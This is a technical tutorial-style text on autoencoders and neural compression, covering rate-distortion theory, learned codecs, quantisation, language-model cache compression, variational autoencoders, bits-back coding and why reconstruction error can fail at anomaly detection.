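With unlimited digits, one real number can hold as much information as two, or a million. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.314 and 0.271 gives 0.321741, and taking alternate digits recovers both. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) gives a smooth formula, built from a few trigonometric and exponential functions, that can reproduce any set of sounds, images or measurements as closely as desired by adjusting a single number. All the information is in that number's digits, and as Buchanan and colleagues point out, writing down a general real number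 exactly takes infinitely many bits.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which limits how much information a narrow layer can hold, but the limit is high. Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, estimates that a standard 32-bit number between −1 and 1 can take about 2³¹ values, so 128 of them can distinguish up to 2³⁹⁶⁸ inputs. At 32 bits each, the 16 middle units in Cottrell and colleagues' image network would take up 512 bits, the same as the original patch, so all the savings in bits came from rounding the units' values.

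Pereg blames loose terminology for the belief that a representation is always a compressed version of the input. Some denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove noise from their input, turn 28 × 28 images, which have 784 pixels, into 1,000 to 2,000 numbers. In principle, a network could also pack several numbers into one by interleaving their digits. A trained network is unlikely to do this, because its output would have to change wildly with tiny changes in the code z. But the layer's width doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't determine how many bits get through.

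Adding noise to z limits the number of bits it can carry. If z is a Gaussian signal with variance S and the network adds independent Gaussian noise with variance N, the mutual information between the signal and the noisy version is ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. A signal with 15 times the variance of the noise carries 2 bits, however many digits the computer stores. The encoder could get around this limit by multiplying z by a thousand, so the training loss also has to restrict the size of z or penalize it, as variational autoencoders do with a penalty measured in bits.

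For other distributions, the mutual information is usually hard to calculate. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (Brekelmans, Moyer and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by making the noise from the encodings of other, randomly chosen examples. These are added together, each scaled down more than the last, so that the noise has the same distribution as the noisy z. If the noise in one number is multiplied by a scale s, that number carries exactly −log₂ s bits (1 bit for s = ½, 2 bits for s = ¼), whatever the distribution of the data.

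### The rate-distortion function

The rate-distortion function R(D) gives the smallest number of bits that allows an average distortion of at most D. If X is the data, X̂ is the copy and d(x, x̂) is the distortion, then

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), subject to average d(X, X̂) ≤ D

The minimum is over every way, deterministic or random, of producing copies from data. No code can use fewer bits on average than this minimum, and codes for long blocks of data can get arbitrarily close to it.

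For a Gaussian variable with variance σ² and squared error as the distortion, the answer is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

when D is below σ², and zero otherwise. At zero bits, the receiver simply guesses the average and makes a mean squared error of σ². Each further bit divides the error by four.

We can derive the formula from the number of bits needed to record x in fine steps of width t. With a Gaussian model, this averages ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − log₂ t bits. A receiver who already has the copy needs only the remaining error. If that error has a mean square of D, describing it takes at most ½ log₂(2πeD) − log₂ t bits on average, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean square. The copy must supply at least the difference, ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, which doesn't depend on t.

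Coding one number at a time does not reach this limit. With one bit, a sender does best by saying whether x is above or below average. The receiver then guesses 0.80σ above or below the average, and the mean squared error is 0.36σ². The formula gives 0.25σ², which is attainable only by coding many numbers together.

When there are several independent Gaussian components, the sender also has to decide how to divide the bits among them. A small fraction of a bit reduces a component's error in proportion to the error that component has now. It is therefore best to spend bits wherever the error is largest, until all the components that receive bits have the same error θ. The total is

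R = Σ max(0, ½ log₂(σⱼ²/θ))

where σⱼ² is the variance of component j. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) calls this the reverse water-filling paradigm, with θ as the water level. A component whose variance is below the water level gets no bits, and its error is just its variance.

The table applies the formula to the points on the page.

| Total distortion | Horizontal error | Vertical error | Horizontal bits | Vertical bits | Total bits |
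|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

If a total distortion of 2 is acceptable, the best code uses 1 bit for the horizontal position and drops the vertical position. For a total distortion of 1, it uses 2 bits and encodes both positions. Using both bits for the horizontal position would reduce the horizontal error to 0.25 but leave the vertical error at 1, for a total of 1.25.

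PCA with one dimension does even worse by this measure. It also leaves an error of 1, but only if the horizontal position gets unlimited bits. A code that stores both dimensions at low precision gets the same error with 2 bits.

Dropping a dimension is therefore the right way to compress when its variance is no larger than the error one would accept in each dimension kept. This is common at low bit rates. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) notes that when few bits are available, the optimal code sends nothing about the components with the lowest variance. As more bits become available, the optimal code describes more components, and fixing the number of dimensions becomes a worse substitute for limiting the number of bits.

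### A learned codec, step by step

A codec is an encoder and decoder that produce and read an actual file. In JPEG and similar standards, engineers chose the transform that prepares an image for rounding. A learned codec uses neural networks for that job and trains them together with a model of the rounded values. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) describes this as the basis of most neural methods for lossy compression. The steps are:

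1. The encoder network transforms the image into an array of numbers.
2. The codec divides each number by a step size and rounds it to a whole number, which is called quantisation.
3. A learned entropy model gives each whole number a probability, and a lossless coder such as an arithmetic coder uses these probabilities to write the file.
4. The receiver recovers the whole numbers exactly, and the decoder network turns them into an approximate copy of the image.

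Training minimises R + λD, where R is the number of bits according to the entropy model, D is the distortion and λ is the weight on distortion. A higher λ gives larger files and more accurate reconstructions.

Suppose a rounded value is 2. If the entropy model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the area under the curve between 1.5 and 2.5 is 0.121, so the value takes 3.05 bits. If the model instead predicts a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the area is 0.683 and the same value takes 0.55 bits. Much of the recent progress in learned codecs has come from better predictions of the mean and standard deviation.

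*Neural Image Compression with Internal-External Prior Fusion and Alignment* (Si, Xu and Gao, 2026) provides a current example. Its codec first sends a small amount of side information, which helps the receiver predict the mean and standard deviation of every value in the main array. It then sends the array in four groups, and the predictions for each group also depend on the groups already decoded. The sender and receiver also share a learned dictionary of 128 entries describing patterns common in photographs. The dictionary adds nothing to the file because, like the networks, it is part of the software.

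Si and colleagues compared their codec with the reference software for VVC, a conventional video standard that can also compress single images. Across seven test sets, their codec used 21.65 percent fewer bits on average for the same squared error. It has 29.9 million parameters and decoded a photograph from the Kodak test set in 52 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card.

A saving of about a fifth is plausible, but small differences between learned codecs are less reliable. *LIC-Audit* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checked 353 published curves of bits against quality and ran eight public codecs. When Fu and colleagues rescored earlier codecs by a single method, the four best saved 17 to 23 percent on three test sets. On one of those sets, changing only how the software padded the image edges reversed the order of two leading codecs. Different runs of the VVC software on the same images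 changed the reported saving by up to 3.56 percentage points.

The entropy model in such a codec is a density model, but it assigns probabilities to arrays of whole numbers, not to images. Many images lead to the same array. In the case of Cottrell and colleagues, there are 2⁵¹² possible patches and only 2⁸⁰ possible codes, so each code stands for 2⁴³² patches on average. The file identifies the group an image belongs to but does not give the image's probability within that group. We could generate a picture by drawing a random array from the entropy model and decoding it, but any picture the decoder never produces would have a probability of zero. To store such a picture exactly, a sender would have to add a correction, as Hinton and Zemel proposed, and would need a probability model for the correction.

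### Rounding, noise and codebooks

Training a neural network requires knowing how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Rounding the encoder's output would remove this information, because the rounded value stays constant over most small changes and jumps at the rest. For example, 2.3 and 2.31 both round to 2, so the slope there is zero, while at 2.5 the rounded value jumps and has no usable slope.

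A common solution is to add random noise, uniform between −½ and ½, instead of rounding during training. The noise causes errors about as large as rounding does, but a small change in the input still changes the output. It also gives a smooth estimate of the number of bits, because the density of the noisy value at any whole number equals the probability of rounding to that number.

Another solution is the straight-through gradient. The network rounds during training, but the training program calculates the slopes as if rounding left the number unchanged. The decoder then learns from the rounded values it will receive in use, although the slopes are wrong.

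Maximov, Merkelov and colleagues (2026), in *DCKV*, found that noise is a poor substitute for rounding at strong compression, when most values round to zero. Their codec compresses data inside a language model. For a typical distribution of values, they calculated that the noise method overestimates the bits by a factor of 1.47 when 92 percent of values round to zero, and by a factor of 5.66 when 99.3 percent do. The noisy values also give the decoder some signal that rounding would have removed. They therefore used noise to estimate the bits and straight-through rounding to make the copies. On two sets of tests, this scored 0.7 and 1.7 points higher than noise alone at strong compression, with no significant difference at milder compression.

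Noise can also be part of the finished codec. *SoftBinary Coding* (2026) describes dithered quantisation, in which the sender and receiver generate the same random offsets from a shared seed. The sender shifts the rounding grid by the offset, and the receiver accounts for the shift. The rounding error then behaves like the noise used in training.

Vector quantisation rounds several numbers at once. The codec has a learned list of vectors, called a codebook, and sends the index of the one nearest to the encoder's output. An index into a codebook of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, or fewer on average if some entries are more common than others and the codec has a model of their probabilities. Gregorová, Desaules and Kalousis (2021), in *Learned transform compression with optimized entropy encoding*, trained the networks and this probability model together. They used a soft version of the choice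 between entries so that gradients could pass through it.

A codebook can place its entries wherever the data are dense, whereas rounding each coordinate separately always gives a rectangular grid. But a single 80-bit codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries, too many to store. Residual vector quantisation avoids this by picking an entry from one codebook, subtracting it, and coding the remainder with the next codebook. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries also use 80 bits but hold only 8,192 vectors. Neural audio codecs such as EnCodec work this way, and can lower the bitrate by sending fewer of the codebook indices. Shin and Lee (2026), in *Measurement-Based Bitrate–Energy–Quality Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Decoders*, found that four neural codecs matched the estimated sound quality of the conventional standards AAC-LC and Opus at lower bitrates, but that decoding generally took more energy.

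### The choice of distortion measure

Squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally in every direction. Suppose vertical errors on the page matter more, so the distortion multiplies their squares by 16. This is equivalent to stretching the page vertically by a factor of four, which raises the vertical variance from 1 to 16. A sender with 1 bit should now use all of it for the vertical position and drop the horizontal one, the reverse of the best choice under plain squared error, even though the data and the number of bits are unchanged.

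Esser and colleagues give an example in which minimising squared error discards the useful part of the data. Their data come from two equally common classes. Horizontally, one class is centred on −1 and the other on +1, each with a variance of 1, so the overall variance is 2. Vertically, both classes are centred on zero with a variance of 3. A linear autoencoder with one middle unit keeps the vertical position, because it varies more, and discards the horizontal position, which is needed to tell the classes apart.

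Something similar can happen with sound. *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission* (2025) tested how well software could confirm a speaker's identity from compressed speech. Neural codecs did better than Opus at low bitrates, where Opus switches to a mode that removes everything above 4 kilohertz. Above about 12 kilobits a second, they did slightly worse than Opus. The paper attributes this to the neural codecs using the extra bits for details that make speech sound better rather than for the tiny variations that distinguish one speaker from another.

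If only a machine will use the copy, the distortion can measure how the machine's output changes. Maximov and colleagues measured distortion this way for the key-value cache of a language model. As the model processes a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each attention layer, and uses them when it processes later tokens. Keeping this cache saves the model from processing the same prompt again. In Qwen3.5-2B, the model they used, the cache takes 12,288 bytes per token, or 1.5 gigabytes for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

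The codec starts as PCA followed by rounding. It reduces the 6,144 numbers stored for each token to 2,048 and rounds each with its own step size. Training then adjusts the transform, the step sizes and the entropy model together, and adds a small nonlinear correction, while the language model stays fixed. The codec drops any component whose typical size is less than a twentieth of its step. Such a component would round to a nonzero value less than once in 20,000 times, so dropping it is much like dropping a component below the water level. The entropy model also uses the text of the prompt, which the receiver already has, to predict the rounded values.

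The language model predicts the same continuation of the prompt twice, once with the exact cache and once with the decoded copy. The distortion is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the altered next-token probabilities from the original ones. Even a large error in the cache adds no distortion if it leaves the predictions unchanged. With λ at 300,000, an extra divergence of 0.001 nats per predicted token counts as much as 300 extra bits per stored token.

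The table compares the codec with KVTC, an earlier cache codec that uses PCA and minimises squared error in the cache itself. Maximov and colleagues built their own version of KVTC because they found no official one. RULER and LongBench are sets of tasks with long prompts, and the figures for compressed caches are changes in score.

| Cache | Bytes per token | RULER, 4,000 tokens | LongBench | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
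|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 12,288 | 94.54 | 42.66 | 94.25 |
| KVTC, mild compression | 548–633 | −0.53 | −0.31 | −0.02 |
| KVTC, strong compression | 263–307 | −3.88 | −4.17 | −6.94 |
| DCKV, λ = 300,000 | 205–221 | −0.56 | −1.75 | −0.45 |
| DCKV, λ = 100,000 | 113–122 | −1.69 | −3.55 | −2.15 |

The cache is more than 55 times smaller than the original at the higher λ and more than 100 times smaller at the lower one. Part of the advantage over KVTC comes from the codec's better entropy model rather than the new distortion measure. A closer comparison is between two simpler versions of the codec, both without the nonlinear correction or predictions from the prompt. The version that kept the original PCA transform used 164 bytes per token and lost 5.3 points on the shorter RULER tasks. The version trained on bits and predictions used 159 bytes and lost 2.3 points.

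The model also stores a fixed amount of other data for each prompt, which the codec does not compress. At 4,000 tokens, this data makes up 81 percent of the storage needed after compression, so the total saving is much smaller than it appears from the table. Lossless decoding of the rounded values requires the predictions to match exactly during encoding and decoding. Maximov and colleagues ran both steps in the same process and haven't shown that the predictions would match on another device.

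The losses were also uneven. On a LongBench task that requires finding the right passage in English text, the score fell by 10 points at the higher λ and by 27 at the lower one. Maximov and colleagues do not know why. The training data may explain it. They trained the codec on the continuations of educational web pages, where the model rarely needs to pick out one exact passage, so losing the details needed for that would have added little to the average distortion.

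## How an autoencoder defines a density and a lossless code

An autoencoder needs two additions before it can assign probabilities to data: a prior p(z), which is a probability distribution over the latent variable, and a decoder that outputs a probability distribution p(x|z) over data instead of a single copy. We can then generate data by drawing z from the prior and drawing x from the distribution that the decoder gives for that z. The probability of x adds up all the ways of producing it:

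p(x) = Σ p(z) p(x|z)

The sum runs over all values of z and becomes an integral if z is continuous.

The encoder does not appear in this formula. Ollivier (2015), in *Auto-encoders*, describes it as a prop for learning a good decoder. The encoder is useful because the sum usually has too many terms to compute, but only a few values of z contribute much to the probability of a given x, and the encoder can learn to find them.

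Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in 2013. It has a prior, a decoder of this kind, and an encoder that also outputs a distribution, q(z|x). The prior is usually Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in z. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and the network samples z from the resulting distribution.

### Squared error as a code length

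Suppose the decoder turns z into a copy x̂, and p(x|z) is Gaussian with standard deviation σ around each component of x̂. Coding x given z then takes as many nats as sending Hinton and Zemel's correction, which is |x − x̂|²/(2σ²) plus a constant if σ is fixed. The copy with the smallest squared error therefore gives the shortest code for x given z.

The value of σ matters when the code must also include z. A squared error of 8 adds 5.8 bits to the code length if σ is 1, but only 1.4 bits if σ is 2, so a larger σ makes it less worthwhile to use bits on a precise z. Raising σ has the same effect as lowering λ, the weight on distortion, in a learned codec.

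Ollivier recommends fitting σ to the data, separately for each component. The best σ² is that component's mean squared error E, and the code length then depends on ½ log₂ E. Halving the typical error saves one bit whether the error was large or small, whereas plain squared error mainly rewards reducing large errors. The logarithm needs a floor at the precision of the data, because otherwise a network could make up for 100 bad predictions by predicting a single component to 100 digits.

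### The ELBO in bits

The true posterior, p(z|x), is the probability of each z given the data, according to the model. By the rules of conditional probability, p(x) p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z), so for every z

−log p(x) = −log p(x|z) − log p(z) + log p(z|x)

The left side does not depend on z, so we can average the right side over values of z drawn from any distribution we like. We choose the encoder's distribution q(z|x), then add and subtract log q(z|x). Writing KL(q ‖ p) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q, we get

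−log p(x) = average of [−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The last divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound on the code length −log p(x). The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the negative of this upper bound.

With base-2 logarithms, every term is a number of bits:

- The average of −log p(x|z) is the distortion, the bits needed to specify x for a receiver who already has z.
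- KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) is the rate, the bits spent on z when the receiver knows only the prior.
- KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) is the number of bits wasted because the encoder's distribution differs from the true posterior.

If a latent number has a standard Gaussian prior and the encoder outputs mean μ and standard deviation s, the rate is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats. For example, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25 give a rate of 2.05 bits. If the encoder outputs the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the rate is zero and z carries no information about x. Training may lead to this result if the decoder is powerful enough.

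Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise rate plus distortion, which is an upper bound on the true code length. Ollivier points out that changing the decoder can shorten the true code length, while changing the encoder only brings the bound closer to it.

The same sum can also be used for lossy compression. *Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs* (2025) trains a Gaussian VAE on a weighted version of the sum, then converts the trained VAE into a codec with a codebook.

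### Bits-back coding

It may seem odd that z could cost only 2.05 bits, because the encoder picks it at random from a continuous range and writing it out to several decimal places would take far more. Bits-back coding achieves this rate by using the random choice to carry part of another message. The sender starts with a string of digits that the receiver needs anyway, and takes these steps:

1. Remove some digits from the end of the string and use them to choose z according to q(z|x). This shortens the string by about −log₂ q(z|x) bits.
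2. Add the code for x given z, which takes −log₂ p(x|z) bits.
3. Add the code for z under the prior, which takes −log₂ p(z) bits.

The receiver reverses the sender's steps, decoding z with the prior and then x with p(x|z). Now that they have x, they can run the encoder, work out which digits led to this choice of z, and put them back.

For example, suppose z has two equally likely values and p(x|z) is 1/8 for both. Sending z and then x takes 1 + 3 = 4 bits. But p(x) is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/8, so the ideal code length is 3 bits. The extra bit tells the receiver which z the sender used, even though either value would have given the same code length.

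Suppose a sender uses bits-back coding to add x to the existing string 01101. Both values of z are equally probable given x, so the sender removes the last digit, 1, and uses it to select the second value. The sender then adds the three-digit code for x, say 010, and the digit 1 for z. The string is now 01100101, three digits longer than before. The receiver reads the final 1 as the second value of z, reads 010 as x, and restores the 1 that the sender removed, which gives 01101 again.

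An encoder that always picks the first value loses the saving, because its choice uses no digits from the string.

| Encoder's probabilities for the two values | Bits removed | Bits added | Net cost | Divergence from true posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 4 | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In each row, the net code length is 3 bits plus the divergence. The same relationship holds in general because the average net code length is rate plus distortion, which, by the derivation above, equals −log₂ p(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

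More randomness in the encoder does not always shorten the code. Suppose p(x|z) is 3/16 for the first value of z and 1/16 for the second, so that p(x) is still ⅛. The true posterior probabilities are now ¾ and ¼. An encoder that chooses z with these probabilities uses 3 bits, while one that chooses evenly uses 3.21 bits and one that always chooses the first value uses 3.42.

### From thought experiment to compressor

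C. S. Wallace described the idea in 1990, and Hinton and van Camp applied it to the weights of a neural network in 1993. At first it was a thought experiment for counting bits. Frey and Hinton built a working version in 1996, and Frey then showed how to chain it, using digits from one item's code to choose the next item's z.

Arithmetic coding is poorly suited to chaining because its decoder recovers symbols in the order they were encoded, while bits-back coding has to remove the most recently written digits first. Frey worked around this by ending the arithmetic code after each item, which added 2 to 32 bits each time.

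*Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables Using Bits Back Coding* (Townsend, Bird and Barber, 2019) replaced the arithmetic coder in bits-back coding with asymmetric numeral systems (ANS), which Duda published in 2009. The combination is called BB-ANS. ANS stores the message as one large integer. For two equally likely symbols, the sender doubles the integer and adds 0 or 1. The receiver checks whether the result is even or odd and reverses the step, so the last symbol encoded is the first one decoded. More generally, encoding a symbol of probability p multiplies the integer by about 1/p, which adds about −log₂ p bits to its length.

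Bits-back coding also handles continuous latent variables. Townsend and colleagues divide the range of z into the same bins for the encoder and the prior. If the bins have width t, choosing z removes −log₂ q(z|x) − log₂ t bits and coding it adds −log₂ p(z) − log₂ t. The two terms in t cancel, so finer bins do not lengthen the code. The sender does need more bits at the start with finer bins, and Townsend and colleagues saw no benefit beyond 16 bits per latent variable.

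They tested BB-ANS on two versions of MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each pixel is black or white in one version and has a brightness from 0 to 255 in the other. The figures below are in bits per pixel.

| | Black and white | Full brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 8 |
| PNG | 0.78 | 2.79 |
| gzip | 0.33 | 1.64 |
| bzip2 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| BB-ANS | 0.19 | 1.41 |
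| Minus the ELBO | 0.19 | 1.39 |

The last two rows show that a real compressor can come within about 1 percent of the bound. Part of the remaining gap arises because the digits that BB-ANS removes are not perfectly random, so z is not an exact draw from q(z|x). On images of full-brightness digits, BB-ANS only just beat bzip2, and the figures leave out the size of the network. Townsend (2021) adds in *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* that the comparison with PNG is not very fair, since extra data takes up a large share of such small PNG files.

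The sender also needs some bits to choose the first z. If there is no other message to send, these have to be filler that is useless to the receiver. Townsend and colleagues needed about 400 bits to start, while an average black-and-white image of a digit takes only about 150. The start-up bits are negligible when spread over the 10,000 images in the test set, but they cancel the whole saving when only one image is sent.

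### Repairing the start-up cost and the encoder gap

Models with several layers of latent variables, in which z₁ generates the image, z₂ generates z₁, and so on, usually fit images better. But BB-ANS has to use digits from the string to choose the values for every layer before it adds any, so the number of digits it needs at the start grows with the number of layers. *Bit-Swap* (Kingma, Abbeel and Ho, 2019) reduces this number by changing the order. It chooses z₁ and immediately codes the image given z₁, which adds enough digits to choose much or all of z₂. It then codes z₁ given z₂, and continues through the layers.

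They compared the two methods on MNIST and on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives bits per brightness or colour value, which takes 8 bits uncompressed.

| Data and number of layers | Method | First image | Average over 100 images | Without start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 | BB-ANS | 21.93 | 1.48 | 1.27 |
| MNIST, 8 | Bit-Swap | 3.34 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
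| CIFAR-10, 8 | BB-ANS | 44.24 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Bit-Swap | 6.53 | 3.82 | 3.79 |
| ImageNet, 4 | BB-ANS | 22.72 | 4.66 | 4.48 |
| ImageNet, 4 | Bit-Swap | 6.97 | 4.50 | 4.48 |

With BB-ANS, the first CIFAR-10 photograph took up more than five times its original size. With Bit-Swap, it took up slightly less than its original size, but still much more than later photographs in the sequence did after compression.

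Bit-Swap does not help when the encoder's distribution differs from the true posterior. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by choosing several candidate values of z instead of one. For each candidate, the ratio p(x, z)/q(z|x) estimates p(x), and the average over N candidates is a better estimate. The net code length is minus the logarithm of that average. In the two-value example, with an encoder that uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected length falls from 3.53 bits with one candidate to 3.40 with two and 3.12 with ten. The method cannot correct for an encoder that gives one value a probability of zero, since that value would never be among the candidates.

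Choosing N candidates separately would multiply the number of start-up bits by about N. Ruan and colleagues instead derive all the candidates from one shared random number, so the start-up bits grow only with the logarithm of N.

They reported savings of 2 to 19 percent. With 50 candidates, the rate for black-and-white digits fell from 0.236 to 0.228 bits per pixel. When they used the model trained on digits to compress handwritten letters, the rate fell from 0.310 to 0.280, almost three times the percentage saving. The largest saving was on a set of folk tunes, where a version for sequences reduced the rate from 5.87 to 4.76 bits per time step. In lossy image compression, they saved more than 15 percent in some simplified tests but found no significant improvement with a more realistic codec.

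The large saving on letters suggests that encoders do worse on unfamiliar data, and Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) tested this in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*. They split the average code length of a VAE into the entropy of the data, the divergence of the model from the data, and the divergence of the encoder from the true posterior. Then they trained a VAE on black-and-white MNIST for 1,000 passes through the training set. The code length kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. When they froze the decoder and refitted the encoder to the test images, most of the rise disappeared, so the encoder had caused most of the overfitting. They propose training the encoder on an equal mixture of real images and images generated by the model, which can produce an unlimited number of them.

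### Later uses of bits-back coding

Lossless image compression has improved a lot since Bit-Swap. Townsend's thesis describes a version of BB-ANS for full-size photographs that uses a network trained on small images. It beat the previous best rate on 2,000 ImageNet pictures by 6.5 percent. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps, can also use bits-back coding if we treat the noisy versions of the image as latent variables. In *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025), one such model compresses CIFAR-10 to 2.37 bits per colour value, compared with 2.71 for an earlier autoregressive diffusion model and 4.14 for the conventional format FLIF.

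For text, most researchers now use models that predict one token at a time, which have no start-up overhead. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) lists such models and latent-variable models with bits-back coding as the two main neural methods for lossless compression. According to *Proteus* (2026), a study of compressing laser scans, the start-up overhead still limits bits-back coding to whole datasets unless the first digits come from some other source. Relative entropy coding is meant to avoid this overhead, but Ruan and colleagues note that its practical versions need latent variables of a particular form.

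Bits-back coding has also been applied to data where the latent variable is an arbitrary choice. For example, a file of 1,000 different records must list them in one of 1,000! possible orders, even if the order means nothing. Using bits from an existing message to select the order recovers about 8,529 bits, or 8.5 bits per record. *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) applies this to the identification numbers in databases of embeddings. *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes shuffle coding, which relies on the same principle, as the state of the art for unordered data. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks that work equally well after their weights are rotated, using the message to select the rotation.

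### What reconstruction error leaves out

A plain autoencoder has a deterministic encoder, which outputs one exact z for each x. If z is continuous, the rate is infinite and the bound is useless. To avoid this, Ollivier adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's output, which amounts to sending z with limited precision. The total code length is then at most the reconstruction error averaged over the noise, plus the code length of z under the prior, minus the bits saved by the limited precision.

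One example is a model with a single latent number z, a standard Gaussian prior, and a decoder that outputs x̂ = z with σ = 1. For x = 2, the most probable z is 1, halfway between the data point and the centre of the prior. The table shows the code length in bits if the encoder outputs 1 plus noise. Recording x in steps of 0.1 would add 3.3 bits to each distortion and each total.

| Variance of the noise | Distortion | Rate | Total |
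|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.05 | 6.64 | 8.69 |
| 0.01 | 2.05 | 3.33 | 5.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 0.86 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 3.49 | 0.94 | 4.43 |

Less noise always improves the reconstruction, but the total is lowest at a variance of 0.5. Ollivier derives this value in general. Let H be the curvature of −ln p(x|z) − ln p(z) at the encoder's output, which measures how fast the cost rises as z moves away. For small noise of variance s², the part of the total that depends on the noise is approximately

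½Hs² − ½ ln s²

which is smallest when s² = 1/H. In the example, the reconstruction error and the prior each contribute 1 to the curvature, so H is 2 and the best variance is 0.5. Because H depends on x, the best noise level is different for each piece of data. If a small change in z would spoil the copy, z needs to be precise, and if not, a rough value is enough.

This resembles training a denoising autoencoder, but Ollivier's analysis adds the noise to z rather than to the input, and it fixes the amount of noise instead of leaving that choice to the designer.

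At the best noise level, the bound includes a penalty of ½ ln H for each latent number. When the reconstruction error is small, H is approximately

1/v + Σ (1/σ²)(∂x̂/∂z)²

where v is the variance of the prior and the sum runs over the components of the copy. The penalty is therefore larger if the decoder's output changes sharply with z. Contractive autoencoders have a similar penalty, but it applies to changes in the encoder's output as the input changes, and the designer sets its weight. In Ollivier's bound, the weight follows from the code length.

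Minimising reconstruction error alone leaves out these terms. If the encoder in the example outputs 2, the exact value of x, with the same noise variance of 0.5, the distortion falls from 2.41 to 1.69 bits, but the rate rises from 0.86 to 3.02 bits, so the total goes up from 3.27 to 4.71 bits.

More basically, reconstruction error is not a likelihood because the density it implies may not integrate to 1. A network that copies every input perfectly has zero error everywhere. If the error were −log p(x) plus a constant, every input would have the same density, and the total probability over an unlimited range would be infinite. A narrow bottleneck doesn't prevent this. For the points on a page, the linear autoencoder that keeps only the horizontal position has zero error on a point 100 units to the right of the centre, but under a Gaussian density with the correct variances, 4 and 1, that point's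 code is about 1,800 bits longer than the code of a point at the centre. A point 2 units above the centre has a squared error of 4, but its code is only 2.9 bits longer.

*What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) shows that a suitable penalty makes an autoencoder's corrections to its input follow the gradient of the log-density. According to the paper, this contradicts earlier work that treated the reconstruction error as an energy, meaning −log p(x) up to a constant.

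### Anomalies that autoencoders copy well

Engineers often detect faults, intrusions or signs of disease by training an autoencoder on normal examples and flagging any input with a high reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can reconstruct points perfectly at any distance from the training data, as with the point far to the right on the page. They also found that small nonlinear networks whose units are linear over part of their range can behave the same way, because no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data.

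They also trained a network on MNIST images of the digits 4, 5 and 7, with two numbers in the bottleneck. They searched the space of z and found an image that resembles none of these digits but has a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any real training digit was 8.47. A network trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

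Bouman and Heskes constructed these images by running the decoder, so the images show what a detector could miss, not how often it would miss something in practice. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random starting weights and the amount of training. This makes the problem difficult to catch, because someone with only normal examples cannot measure how well the detector will perform on future anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for badly placed regions of low error before relying on a network.

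In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction error on kinds of damage that do occur in practice. They trained networks on clean photographs and used the error to pick out noisy, blurred, rainy and underwater pictures. The scores in the table are the probability that a damaged picture has a higher error than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

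| Damage | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Push-and-pull training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 |
| Average of all 16 tests | 0.504 | 0.452 | 0.929 |

The plain autoencoder copied almost everything well, including blurred pictures. The VAE, scored on reconstruction error alone, did worse than guessing on blur because it lost fine detail, and blurred pictures have little of it. Its squared error was about nine times smaller under the strongest blur than on clean pictures.

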